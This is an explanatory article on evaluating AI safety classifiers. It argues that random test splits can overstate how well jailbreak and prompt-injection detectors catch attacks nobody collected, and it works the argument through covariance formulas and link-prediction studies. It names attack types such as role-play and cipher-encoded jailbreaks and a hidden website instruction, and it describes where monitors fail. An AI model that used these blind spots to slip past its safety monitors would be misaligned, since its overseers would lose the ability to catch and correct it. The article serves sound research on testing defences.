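# Random and sampling-aware test splits in the evaluation of safety classifiers

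## What does a held-out test set measure?

A safety classifier labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Developers train it on collected and labelled examples, and they hold some back, usually chosen at random, to test how well it works. Testing on a random sample is a sound way to predict performance on more examples of the same kind, but it is less clear how well it predicts performance on the kinds of examples nobody collected.

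NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), for example, is a detector that checks a user's prompt before it reaches a language model. It flags jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. On the test split of NeuralTrust's own private dataset, it labelled 99.2% of prompts correctly. NeuralTrust does not state how it drew that split, though a random draw is the usual practice. On nine benchmarks from independent sources, the detector's accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 95.7%. Someone deciding whether to install it therefore has ten accuracy figures to choose from, and none of them covers attacks that were never collected in a dataset.

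### Training, validation and test sets

Evaluators hold data back because a classifier adapts to the particular examples it learns from. *Supervised Classification* (2017) calls it a major mistake, and one people still make, to build a classifier on all available samples and then estimate its error on those same samples.

A classifier's score on its own training data can be badly misleading. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers built a detector for malicious instructions planted where a computer-using AI agent will see them. They then shuffled the labels of the training examples, so that there was no real pattern to learn, and retrained the detector. It reached an AUC of 1.000 on the shuffled training data but only 0.492 on the real test set (AUC is a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The detector took in 107,520 numbers per example, which gave it enough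 room to memorise any labelling.

Developers use a third portion of the data, the validation set, to choose how long to train, which settings to use and where to put the alarm threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) pooled prompts from nine public sources, shuffled them, and put 70% into training, 15% into validation and 15% into the test set. Developers should use the test set last and, as the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* advises, ideally only once.

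Reusing a test set can quickly make its results unreliable. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) works through a worst case in which k classifiers guess at random, and only those that get more than half of the n test items right are included in a majority vote. The vote's accuracy on the test set exceeds one half by a margin of the order of √(k/n), but on new data it is still no better than chance.

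Cross-validation produces several test results from one dataset. The developer cuts the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Redrawing the random split many times also produces several results. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) used 30 random splits in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. Their best jailbreak detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, averaged an AUC of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.002 across the runs.

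### Why a random split is fair, and to what

Suppose a process generates cases independently, and a developer collects a batch of them. In a random split, every item in the batch has the same chance of landing in the test set. The developer then builds the classifier without using the test items. Those items do not differ systematically from the cases the process will generate next, so the error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on those future cases.

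The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the test set. If the true error rate is e and the test set has n items, the measured rate centres on e with a standard deviation of √(e(1−e)/n). This is largest when e is one half, where 2,500 items give a standard deviation of 0.01. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) arrives at the same figure and points out that doubling the precision takes four times as many items. For a detector that errs on 1% of cases, 2,500 items give a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. But the precision of the measured share of attacks caught depends on the number of attacks in the test set. The test set in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* had 20 positive cases, so each missed attack would lower that share by five percentage points.

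*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of a widely used image dataset, gives two conditions for a held-out test set to measure how well a classifier performs on the cases of interest. The test set must come from the same distribution as those cases, and the classifier must not depend on the test set. A careful developer can ensure the second condition, but the first is harder even to check because, as the same paper notes, people usually lack a precise definition of the distribution they have in mind. *Robustness quantification* (2025) notes that researchers often tacitly assume the first condition holds.

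The cases in a dataset can differ from the target population, which is the set of cases on which one wants to know the classifier's performance. The collection process determines which cases enter the dataset. Runestone Academy gives the example of a loan-approval system. Its target population might be people in a given state who have applied for loans before, while the dataset contains only those who appeared in public records or answered a survey.

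For a jailbreak detector, the target population might be every prompt that users will send next year. The data collected is usually much narrower. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where people posted attacks and voted on them, and the researchers sampled each attack in proportion to its net votes. They excluded attacks spread over several turns of conversation and attacks generated by computer search. They would have preferred to test on traffic from the companies that run the models, but privacy restrictions prevented this. These choices are sensible, but an attack whose inventor kept it private had little chance of being included, however well it worked.

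A random split of a dataset like this one estimates performance only on prompts that the same process would collect, and repeating the split does not change that. The standard deviation of 0.002 that Hawkins and colleagues found measures chance variation within one pool of prompts, whose jailbreaks came from just two earlier collections (1,405 from one and 78 from the other). *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) repeats a random split and describes the new split as "not a second population of jailbreaks".

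The random-split figure might still be about right for the target population. Hawkins and colleagues also withheld all the examples of one attack type at a time, such as role-play prompts or appeals to the model's ethics, and trained on the others. Across the five types they tried, the detector still caught between 92% and 100% of the unfamiliar attacks. This is mildly reassuring, though the withheld types came from the same two collections, and the researchers had used a model to sort the unlabelled jailbreaks into types. Testing on later data is harsher. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and didn't retrain it, and over nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

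The alternative to a random split is a sampling-aware split, which is meant to make the test set differ from the training set in the way that unseen cases differ from collected ones. Majhi and colleagues made roughly this kind of split from the corpus they had already split at random, training on four of its nine sources and testing on the other five. They say the two splits test different aspects of generalisation, which seems right.

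### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Fifty of the harmful prompts are blatant and score higher than every harmless prompt. The other fifty are subtler, and each scores higher than 960 of the harmless prompts and lower than the remaining 40.

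AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a harmful prompt, scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. The 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases form 100,000 pairs. The 50 blatant prompts score higher in all 50,000 of their pairs and the 50 subtle ones in 50 × 960 = 48,000 of theirs, so the AUC is 98,000 / 100,000 = 0.98.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. If ten of the 1,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold, the rate is 1%. Developers generally fix the rate first and then set the threshold to match. For an allowed false-positive rate α, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores from a set of harmless prompts. With α at 1%, 99% of those prompts score at or below the threshold.

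The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that score above the threshold for that rate. In the example, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold just below the ten highest-scoring harmless prompts. The subtle attacks all score below it, so the detection rate is 50%. At a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold drops below the top 50 harmless prompts, the subtle attacks all score above it, and the detection rate rises to 100%. The AUC is 0.98 in both cases. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most prompts from one family of attacks at the threshold its operators use.

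Operators want low false-positive rates because most traffic is harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate will catch 900 attacks in a million prompts and flag 9,990 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. Low rates are also the hardest to measure, because they depend on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. At a rate of 0.1%, a test set with 1,000 harmless prompts produces only one false alarm. *PromptShield* (2025), which presents a detector for prompt injections, found that just changing which random items went into the validation set shifted its results somewhat, most of all at extremely low false-positive rates.

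### The systems under test

Harmful-request classifiers, the most general safety classifiers, judge whether a prompt asks for something dangerous or forbidden. Closely related models judge the response. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a model that handles these as separate tasks, and tests it on five public benchmarks of prompts and four of responses.

Attack detectors flag attempts to manipulate a model, including jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and prompt injections, in which the user is the victim. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that the model processes, such as an email or a web page. The card for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) gives the example of an instruction hidden in a website to recommend one product over all others.

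Many attack detectors are text classifiers, which take only the text as input. Others are activation probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) runs Llama-3.1-8B on each prompt, records the final-layer activations at the last token of the user's message, and fits a logistic regression to them. A probe adds little computation because the protected model has to process the prompt anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence in which a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 screens the traffic first and selects what goes on to a separate classifier model.

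Capability evaluations, by contrast, measure what a model can do, typically by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and reporting the share it gets right. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks of this general type have become the dominant way of evaluating machine-learning models. They may involve no classifier or random split, but the collected cases can still differ from the target population, because someone chose the tasks and readers take the score to describe a wider range of tasks.

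### Missing links in networks

Some of the clearest work on this problem comes from link prediction, a field with no connection to AI safety. Researchers rarely have complete data on a large network, such as Facebook users and their friendships, so they try to predict which unobserved links exist. The simpler methods score every unlinked pair of users, for example by the number of friends they share, and predict links between the pairs with the highest scores. To test such a method, researchers have conventionally hidden a random tenth of the known links and computed an AUC, here the chance that a hidden link scores higher than a pair with no link. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Local Information Based Link Prediction*, objected that the links missing from a real dataset are seldom a random sample. A crawler that starts from one user and works outwards through friends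 of friends favours users with many friends and may never reach whole regions of the network. When they hid the links such a crawler would miss, most methods did worse. They could run this experiment because a crawler follows an explicit procedure that anyone can repeat on a fully known network, whereas nobody has such a procedure for how jailbreaks get into datasets.

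## When does a random split overstate performance?

A random split overstates a classifier's performance when the cases that get into the dataset are easier for the classifier than the cases that stay out. This was true for most link-prediction methods, which did worse on the links a crawler would miss. If the cases in the dataset are harder, the split understates performance, and if they are equally hard, it gives the right figure.

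### The error for a fixed classifier

Suppose a trained classifier is held fixed. Each case x in the target population is a prompt with its correct label. Let π(x) be the probability that the collection process picks up case x, and A(x) the probability that the classifier labels it correctly. The quantity of interest is population accuracy, E[A], where E is the average over the target population.

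On average, a random split gives the classifier's accuracy on collected cases. A case turns up among these in proportion to π(x), which makes collected-data accuracy a weighted average, E[πA] / E[π]. Subtracting population accuracy gives the error:

E[πA] / E[π] − E[A] = (E[πA] − E[π]E[A]) / E[π] = Cov(π, A) / E[π]

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The covariance is positive if cases that are more likely to be collected also tend to be more likely to be classified correctly.

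One may also want to know how the classifier does on the uncollected cases alone. Each of these carries the weight 1 − π(x), so accuracy on them is (E[A] − E[πA]) / (1 − E[π]). Subtracting this from collected-data accuracy and putting both over a common denominator leaves:

collected accuracy − uncollected accuracy = Cov(π, A) / (E[π](1 − E[π]))

Suppose half the attacks in a population are role-play attacks, in which the user asks the model to act as a character without rules, and half are encoded attacks, in which the user writes the request in a cipher. The detector catches 95% of the role-play attacks and 50% of the encoded ones. The collection process picks up each role-play attack with probability 0.8 and each encoded attack with probability 0.2. Within each type, the chance that an attack is collected doesn't depend on whether the detector catches it.

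Here E[π] is 0.5 and E[A] is 0.725. E[πA] is (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.43, so the covariance is 0.43 − 0.5 × 0.725 = 0.0675. Dividing by 0.5 gives an error of 13.5 percentage points: the random split gives 86%, and the population figure is 72.5%. Dividing by 0.25 instead gives a gap of 27 points between collected and uncollected attacks, so the detector catches only 59% of the attacks that nobody collected. Other collection chances, with the same detector, give other results:

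| Chance of collecting a role-play / an encoded attack | Random split | Whole population | Uncollected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 86% | 72.5% | 59% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 59% | 72.5% | 86% |

A random split overstates a fixed classifier's accuracy only if the collection process over-represents cases that are easy for the classifier. If the process over-represents hard cases, the split understates accuracy. If collection is unrelated to difficulty, the split's accuracy estimate is correct on average, however much of the population is missing.

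The formula comes from survey statistics. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces it to 1954 work on ratio estimators and uses a version in which each member of the population is either in the dataset or not, with no probabilities involved. This version is an exact identity and needs no assumptions about how the data arose.

The error relative to the whole population equals the uncollected share times the gap between collected and uncollected cases (0.5 × 27 = 13.5 in the example). The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) makes the same point about people who don't answer surveys, and cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the resulting bias. In one comparison, a survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one with 50% gave statistically indistinguishable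 results on 77 of 84 items. Surveys of volunteering were much less accurate, because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys.

### More data, and comparisons between classifiers

Collecting more cases by the same process does not reduce the error. If the collection chances in the example fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.008 and 0.002, the covariance and E[π] both shrink a hundredfold, and the random split still gives 86%. The detector's figure on the uncollected attacks rises to 72.4%, because they now make up nearly the whole population. A developer who went from the lower chances to the higher ones would collect a hundred times as many attacks and get a more precise estimate, but the random split would still overstate performance by the same amount.

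Meng rewrites the error as the product of three terms: the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity measured; the factor √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the population in the dataset; and the standard deviation of the quantity. If f is 1%, the second term is about 10, so for a detector that is right on 72.5% of cases, a correlation of only 0.01 would make the random split's estimate wrong by 4.4 points. Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between a voter's support for Donald Trump and their reporting it. With a correlation of that size, the answers of 2.3 million voters estimate Trump's share no better than a true random sample of about 400.

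A developer choosing between two detectors may only need to know which is more accurate. The same algebra applies to the difference in their accuracies, A₁ − A₂, so the error in the comparison is Cov(π, A₁ − A₂) / E[π]. The error is zero if this difference is uncorrelated with how easily a case is collected. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found something close to this for image classifiers. It evaluated them on new test sets built by closely following the original collection procedures. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

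The ranking of detectors on the collected data can differ from their ranking across the population when they are weak on different types of attack. Suppose a rival detector catches 85% of role-play attacks and 75% of encoded ones. On the collected data it scores 83%, below the first detector's 86%. Across the population it catches 80% of attacks, while the first detector catches 72.5%.

### Which cases get collected

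Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, demonstrated the error on real records of donations to a charity. The average donation in the full data was 15.62. Zadrozny then kept each donor in the four lower income bands with probability 0.3 and each in the four higher bands with probability 0.9, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Richer donors gave more, so the sample averages were consistently too high. Because Zadrozny had set the selection probabilities, the bias could be corrected by importance weighting, which weights each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

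Nobody sets the probability that a given jailbreak is collected, and a random split could plausibly overstate or understate a detector's performance. Attacks that spread widely are easy to collect and may well be easy to detect too, because the training data contains many variants of them. Data cleaning can also make a test set too easy. Storkey, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of researchers who discard illegible characters from a handwriting dataset, although some characters are more likely than others to be written unclearly. A team that drops every prompt its annotators disagree about would probably be removing hard cases too. But a team that keeps only the attacks that got past an earlier detector is deliberately collecting hard cases, and its test set could make a detector look worse than it will be in use. In the network experiments, where researchers can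 compute the answer, random splits erred in both directions.

### Worse training data

So far the classifier has stayed fixed, but biased collection also makes the classifier itself worse by leaving information out of the training data. This is separate from the measurement error caused by the composition of the test set. Suppose that the detector in the example would have caught 93% of role-play attacks and 70% of encoded ones, or 81.5% overall, if it had been trained on a representative sample of the same size. Biased collection has then lowered its real performance by nine points, to 72.5%, but the loss is not visible in the random split's figure of 86%.

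How much performance a classifier loses depends partly on how it learns. Zadrozny studied samples in which an example's chance of being collected depends only on its input, and divided learning methods into two groups. In the long run, methods in the first group depend only on how labels relate to inputs, while methods in the second also depend on which inputs are common. Logistic regression is in the first group, so with enough data it learns the same classifier from a biased sample as from a random one, as long as every kind of input has some chance of being collected. Naive Bayes, which treats an input's features as independent within each class, is in the second group and learns a different classifier from the biased sample.

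To test this, Zadrozny trained several methods on census-style records in which people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, and tested them all on the same full, unbiased test set to isolate the effect of training. For logistic regression, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes trained on biased samples had a higher error rate with more data. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, improved with more data, but a gap remained. Decision trees did well, which Zadrozny had not expected.

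*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives a more general answer, which depends on whether the model can represent the true relationship. If it can, ordinary unweighted fitting is best in large samples, even when the sample is biased. If it can't, the model will fit well where the training data is dense and badly elsewhere, as when a straight line is fitted to curved data. In large samples, it is then best to weight each training case by how common its kind is in the population relative to the sample. In moderate samples, partial weighting is best.

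These results are somewhat reassuring for anyone training a large, flexible model, but they describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. Zadrozny notes that with a finite sample, estimates are noisier for the kinds of input that the process seldom collects. The guarantee does not cover attack types that have no chance of being collected.

Lost training information can also change the direction of the measurement error. If two attack types are equally easy to learn from equal amounts of data, but the collection process picks up four times as many examples of one, the detector will probably learn that type better. Its accuracy is then higher on the type more likely to be collected, so the covariance between accuracy and collection probability is positive and a random split overstates performance. This gives some reason to expect overstatement for trained detectors in general, unless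 the rarely collected cases are inherently easier. The size of the effect will vary. Hawkins and colleagues' detector still caught at least 92% of each attack type they withheld from its training, so it lost little by not seeing them.

Moving cases from the training set to the test set changes both sets at once. If a developer holds out every encoded attack, the detector may catch fewer than 50% of them because it saw none in training. That figure would be too pessimistic for a detector trained on all the collected data. To separate the effects of changing each set, a developer can run one fixed classifier on two test sets, or train two classifiers on different data and run both on the same test set.

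### Covariate shift, base rates and labels

Covariate shift is one kind of difference between collected data and later cases. The mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input does not. In Storkey's example, a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, and a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given habit. The example of the role-play and encoded attacks is also a covariate shift, since the prompts are attacks whether or not anyone collects them.

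Storkey argues that covariate shift does not affect a model that correctly describes how the answer depends on the input, because its prediction for a given smoker is as good after the ban as before. The average error can still change, because it depends on how many people of each kind there are. This is why Zadrozny thinks it more important to correct for biased selection when evaluating a classifier than when training it. Zadrozny's claim that such selection always affects evaluation is slightly too strong. By the covariance formula, it does so only if accuracy is correlated with an example's chance of being collected. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) offers the term "prediction error modifiers" for reasoning about when a performance figure carries over from one population to another.

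The covariance formula also covers a change in base rates (the shares of harmful and harmless cases) when the change comes from how the cases were collected. Suppose a detector catches 86% of attacks and clears 99% of harmless prompts. Its accuracy is 92.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 99.0% if only one prompt in a thousand is an attack. The test set understates overall accuracy because its builders were far more likely to collect attacks, which the detector gets wrong more often, than harmless prompts. The detection rate and the false-positive rate don't change, because each is computed within one group. AUC doesn't change either, because it depends only on those two rates across thresholds.

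Selection can also depend on both the input and the label. Storkey reserves "sample selection bias" for selection that depends on the label, while Zadrozny uses it mostly for selection that depends only on the input. Economists are usually concerned with Storkey's kind. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that fitting a relationship to a non-randomly selected sample is like leaving a relevant variable out of the analysis. Wages are a standard example, because economists observe them only for people who have jobs. Suppose having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not what employers would pay her. Among women who work, children can still appear to predict wages, because those who took a job despite having children may differ in other ways that affect pay. A classifier could learn a similar false pattern from a feature that affects only which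 prompts get collected. Heckman's remedy is to estimate the selection process, then add a correction term to the analysis.

Labels can also be missing selectively. If moderators label only the prompts they choose to review, and choose them partly for reasons no dataset records, the labelled prompts may differ from the rest in ways nobody can adjust for. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error rate measured on such labels can stay wrong however large the sample grows. The covariance formula still holds here, but nobody can determine π.

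It does not hold when the correct labels change. Suppose a company adopts a new policy that permits some of the prompts in the example, so that flagging them becomes a mistake, and the share of correct verdicts across the population falls from 72.5% to 67.5%. The random split's 86% is now 18.5 points too high. The covariance still accounts for 13.5 of those points, and the new policy accounts for the other five. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average error into the same two parts, one due to the mix of inputs and one due to the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses three parts, because it separates a rise in hard cases that were common in training from poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training. That separation is close to the distinction between test composition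 and lost training information.

Meng's identity applies only when the recorded values can be trusted, so it does not cover mislabelled data. It also does not cover test items from outside the target population, such as machine-written prompts of a kind no user would send.

### What happens to AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how often a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one, so a poor sample of either class can distort it. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020), which covers medical prediction models, warns that differences between ROC curves are hard to interpret when the mix of cases differs.

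We first consider the sample of attacks, assuming the sample of harmless prompts is sound. For each attack, let G be the chance that it scores above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUC is the average of G over attacks, so the earlier derivation holds with G in place of A, and the error is Cov(π, G) / E[π]. Suppose role-play and encoded attacks are equally common, and a role-play attack outranks 99% of harmless prompts while an encoded attack outranks 80%. The population AUC is then 0.895. If the chance of collection is 0.8 for role-play attacks and 0.2 for encoded attacks, the random split gives an AUC of 0.952, and the AUC for the uncollected attacks is 0.838.

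Suppose the attacks are a fair sample but the harmless prompts are not. In real traffic, say, 95% of harmless prompts are ordinary and 5% are borderline, such as a novelist's question about poisons. The detector ranks an attack above an ordinary prompt 98% of the time and above a borderline one 75% of the time, so the population AUC is 0.969. Test builders who want a demanding benchmark might collect equal numbers of each, and a random split of their data would give 0.865. Only the mix of harmless prompts differs between the two calculations. If the builders also collected too many easy attacks, the two errors would partly cancel, and the AUC could be close to the population value even though both samples were skewed.

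In link-prediction experiments on a fully known network, the bias affects only the positive examples, which are the hidden links. Researchers know which pairs of users have no link, so they can keep those pairs the same and change only which links they hide. But hiding different links also changes the network the method works from, so a fall in AUC can reflect lost information as well as links that are harder to predict.

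## What happened when missing links were held out the way crawlers miss them?

Two studies from 2011 tested link prediction on links chosen in a biased way. In *Uncovering missing links with cold ends*, Zhu, Lü and colleagues grouped the links of known networks by how well connected their ends were and measured accuracy on each group separately. Zhao and colleagues built on that work by using simulated crawlers to select which links to hide. In both studies, a method's AUC and the choice of the best method depended heavily on which links were missing.

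Zhu and colleagues suspected that the missing links in real data mostly join obscure nodes. A web crawler easily finds a hyperlink between two famous pages but may never reach a page that few others link to. In biology, researchers have to establish each molecular interaction by experiment, and Zhu and colleagues cite estimates that 80% of the interactions in yeast and 99.7% of those in humans were still unknown. They thought an interaction between two important proteins was less likely to be unknown. If they were right, the links held out by a random split would join better-connected nodes than the links a method has to find in practice.

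### Sorting links by popularity

Zhu and colleagues define a link's popularity as the number of other links at one end multiplied by the number of other links at the other end. For a link between nodes x and y, this is (k_x − 1)(k_y − 1), where k is a node's degree, the number of links it has. A link between nodes of degree 5 and 9 has a popularity of 32, and one between nodes of degree 40 and 50 has a popularity of 1,911.

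They ranked all the links in a network by popularity and split the ranking into ten equal bands. For each band, they ran 100 trials, each time hiding a random half of the band, computing scores from the remaining 95% of the network's links, and measuring the AUC for the hidden ones. One of their four networks was the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 297 neurons and 2,148 links, so each test set there had about 107 links.

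They compared ten scores, of which four are enough to follow the result. Γ(x) stands for the set of x's neighbours:

- Common neighbours: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|, the number of neighbours that x and y share.
- Resource allocation: the sum of 1/k_z over every shared neighbour z, so that a shared neighbour with few links counts for more.
- Preferential attachment: k_x × k_y, which ignores shared neighbours and favours pairs of well-connected nodes.
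- The Leicht-Holme-Newman index: |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)| / (k_x × k_y).

The denominator of the last score, k_x × k_y, is proportional to the number of neighbours x and y would be expected to share if the network were rewired at random while keeping every node's degree. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the score therefore compares the number of shared neighbours with the number expected by chance.

The AUCs on the *C. elegans* network were as follows. The last row is the plain average over all ten bands.

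| Band tested (average popularity) | Common neighbours | Resource allocation | Preferential attachment | Leicht-Holme-Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular tenth (57) | 0.615 | 0.653 | 0.247 | 0.755 |
| Second tenth (110) | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.435 | 0.787 |
| Fifth tenth (283) | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.806 | 0.732 |
| Eighth tenth (650) | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.956 | 0.684 |
| Most popular tenth (1,987) | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.995 | 0.649 |
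| Average of ten bands | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Preferential attachment predicts the most popular links almost perfectly but does much worse than random guessing on the least popular ones. Of the ten scores, the Leicht-Holme-Newman index does worst on the most popular tenth of links and best on the least popular tenth.

A random test set draws about equally from all ten bands, so the average row shows roughly what AUC a random split would give. On that average, resource allocation is the best of the ten scores and the Leicht-Holme-Newman index is the worst. If the links missing from a real dataset were all like the least popular tenth, a random split would overstate the AUC of common neighbours by about 0.22 and that of preferential attachment by about 0.50. It would understate the AUC of the Leicht-Holme-Newman index by about 0.03, and a researcher who relied on the random split would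 reject that index even though it is the best at predicting those missing links.

### Why the order reverses

Suppose two busy neurons have 40 and 50 links and share ten neighbours, while two quiet neurons have three and four links and share one. Common neighbours gives the busy pair a score of 10 and the quiet pair a score of 1. Preferential attachment gives them 2,000 and 12. The Leicht-Holme-Newman index gives the busy pair 10/2,000 = 0.005 and the quiet pair 1/12 = 0.083, so it ranks the quiet pair higher.

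The result was close to inevitable for preferential attachment. Hiding a link lowers the degree of both its nodes by one, so the link's score becomes (k_x − 1)(k_y − 1), which is its popularity, or slightly less if the experimenters also hid other links at the same nodes. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the links by popularity, they were therefore in effect sorting them by preferential attachment score. The published network statistics imply that two unlinked neurons have an average degree product of about 190. The least popular tenth of real links averages 57, so most unlinked pairs score higher and the AUC falls below 0.5.

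Common neighbours has a milder version of the same problem. A neuron with three links can share at most three neighbours with another neuron, whereas two unlinked neurons that each have many links may share several by chance. The Leicht-Holme-Newman index corrects for this, but it overcorrects for most links. Zhu and colleagues found that the 100 pairs each method ranked most likely to be linked had an average popularity of 137 for common neighbours and zero for the Leicht-Holme-Newman index. Nearly all of the index's top predictions therefore involved a neuron with only one recorded link.

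The Leicht-Holme-Newman index also ranked first of the ten methods on the least popular tenth of links in the other three networks, which connect US airports, political blogs and scientists who have written papers together. Its lead over the other methods varied a great deal. Among airports, it scored 0.903 and common neighbours scored 0.742. Among scientists, it scored 0.992, common neighbours did nearly as well on these unpopular links at 0.973, and preferential attachment scored 0.095.

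### An adjustable index and three real sampling methods

Since no single score did well across all the bands, Zhu and colleagues proposed one with an adjustable exponent λ:

s = |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)| / (k_x × k_y)^λ

The score is common neighbours when λ is 0, the older Salton index when λ is 0.5, and the Leicht-Holme-Newman index when λ is 1. A negative λ favours popular links because it turns the division into a multiplication. On *C. elegans*, the best λ was 2.2 for the least popular tenth of links and about −3 for the most popular tenth.

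With λ at 2.2, the AUC on the least popular tenth rose to 0.821. But Zhu and colleagues chose each λ by testing which value worked best on the hidden links. Someone with an incomplete network doesn't have those links, and would have to guess λ from what they knew about how the data was collected.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cutting a ranking into tenths is far from how anyone really samples a network. They therefore tested the adjustable index on the links missed by three sampling methods:

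- In acquaintance sampling, the sampler picks a random node and records one of its links at random, then repeats. In a network of N nodes, each step picks a given link with probability (1/N)(1/k_x + 1/k_y). Links between well-connected nodes have the lowest chance, so they tend to go missing.
- In random-walk sampling, a walker moves from node to node along randomly chosen links and records each link it uses. It visits a node in proportion to its degree k, and takes any particular link out of that node with probability 1/k. The two factors cancel, so in the long run every link has the same chance of selection at each step.
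- Path-based sampling imitates the mapping of internet routes. The sampler sends simulated packets along shortest paths between random pairs of nodes and records the links that carry more than one packet. Links at the edge of the network carry little traffic and tend to go missing.

When these methods recorded 90% of the *C. elegans* links, the missed links had an average popularity of 1,031 under acquaintance sampling, 501 under the random walk and 297 under path-based sampling, compared with 523 for the whole network. The best λ was negative for acquaintance sampling and positive for path-based sampling, consistent with the results on the ten bands.

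The missing links were clearly less popular than average under only one of the three methods, and under acquaintance sampling they were about twice as popular as average. Even path-based sampling missed links that were, on average, about as popular as those in the fifth band, where resource allocation was the best of the ten scores and the Leicht-Holme-Newman index was the worst. This comparison is rough, because a mixture of very popular and very unpopular links can have the same average. Still, it suggests that the complete reversal on the least popular tenth is more extreme than a real sampling method would produce.

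Zhu and colleagues considered a fourth method, snowball sampling, in which a crawler collects all the neighbours of the nodes it already has. They excluded it because they thought it leaves out whole nodes rather than links between known nodes. Zhao and colleagues included it under its other name, breadth-first search.

### Five ways of choosing the training links

Zhao and colleagues tested the same ten scores on nine networks, ranging in size from 332 airports to 33,696 email addresses. In each run, a sampler recorded links until it had 90% of them, and the remaining 10% became the test set. They did this 100 times for each combination of network and sampler.

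Breadth-first search starts at a random node, records all of that node's links and adds its neighbours to a queue. It then takes the next node from the queue and does the same. The crawler records a link as soon as it visits either end, so the links it misses are those between two nodes it never visited. Many of these nodes still appear in the data as neighbours of visited ones, which largely answers the objection from Zhu and colleagues. (Later work such as *Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns* (2024) uses samplers that keep a link only if they have collected both ends.)

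A crawler like this reaches well-connected nodes early, because a node with ten links can be reached through any of them. In *Towards Unbiased BFS Sampling*, Kurant, Markopoulou and Thiran (2011) report that their breadth-first crawl of Facebook found users with 324 friends on average, when the true average was 94. They also prove that, in random networks with any given set of degrees, this bias shrinks as the crawl covers more of the network and disappears once the crawl is complete.

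The Metropolis-Hastings random walk corrects the bias towards nodes with many links. At a node of degree k_i, the walker picks a random neighbour, of degree k_j. It always moves there if the neighbour has no more links than the current node, and otherwise moves with probability k_i/k_j. If it moves, it records the link; if not, it stays and picks again. Because the walker rejects some moves towards nodes with more links, it visits all nodes equally often in the long run. Gjoka, Kurant and colleagues (2009) used this walk in *A Walk in Facebook* and found an average of 95.2 friends, close to the true figure.

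This walk visits nodes equally often, so it gives a fair sample of users, but it tends to miss links to hubs. Under its transition rule, the walker uses a given link at a rate proportional to 1/max(k_i, k_j). It therefore crosses a link to a node with 1,000 neighbours a hundredth as often as a link between two nodes with ten neighbours each.

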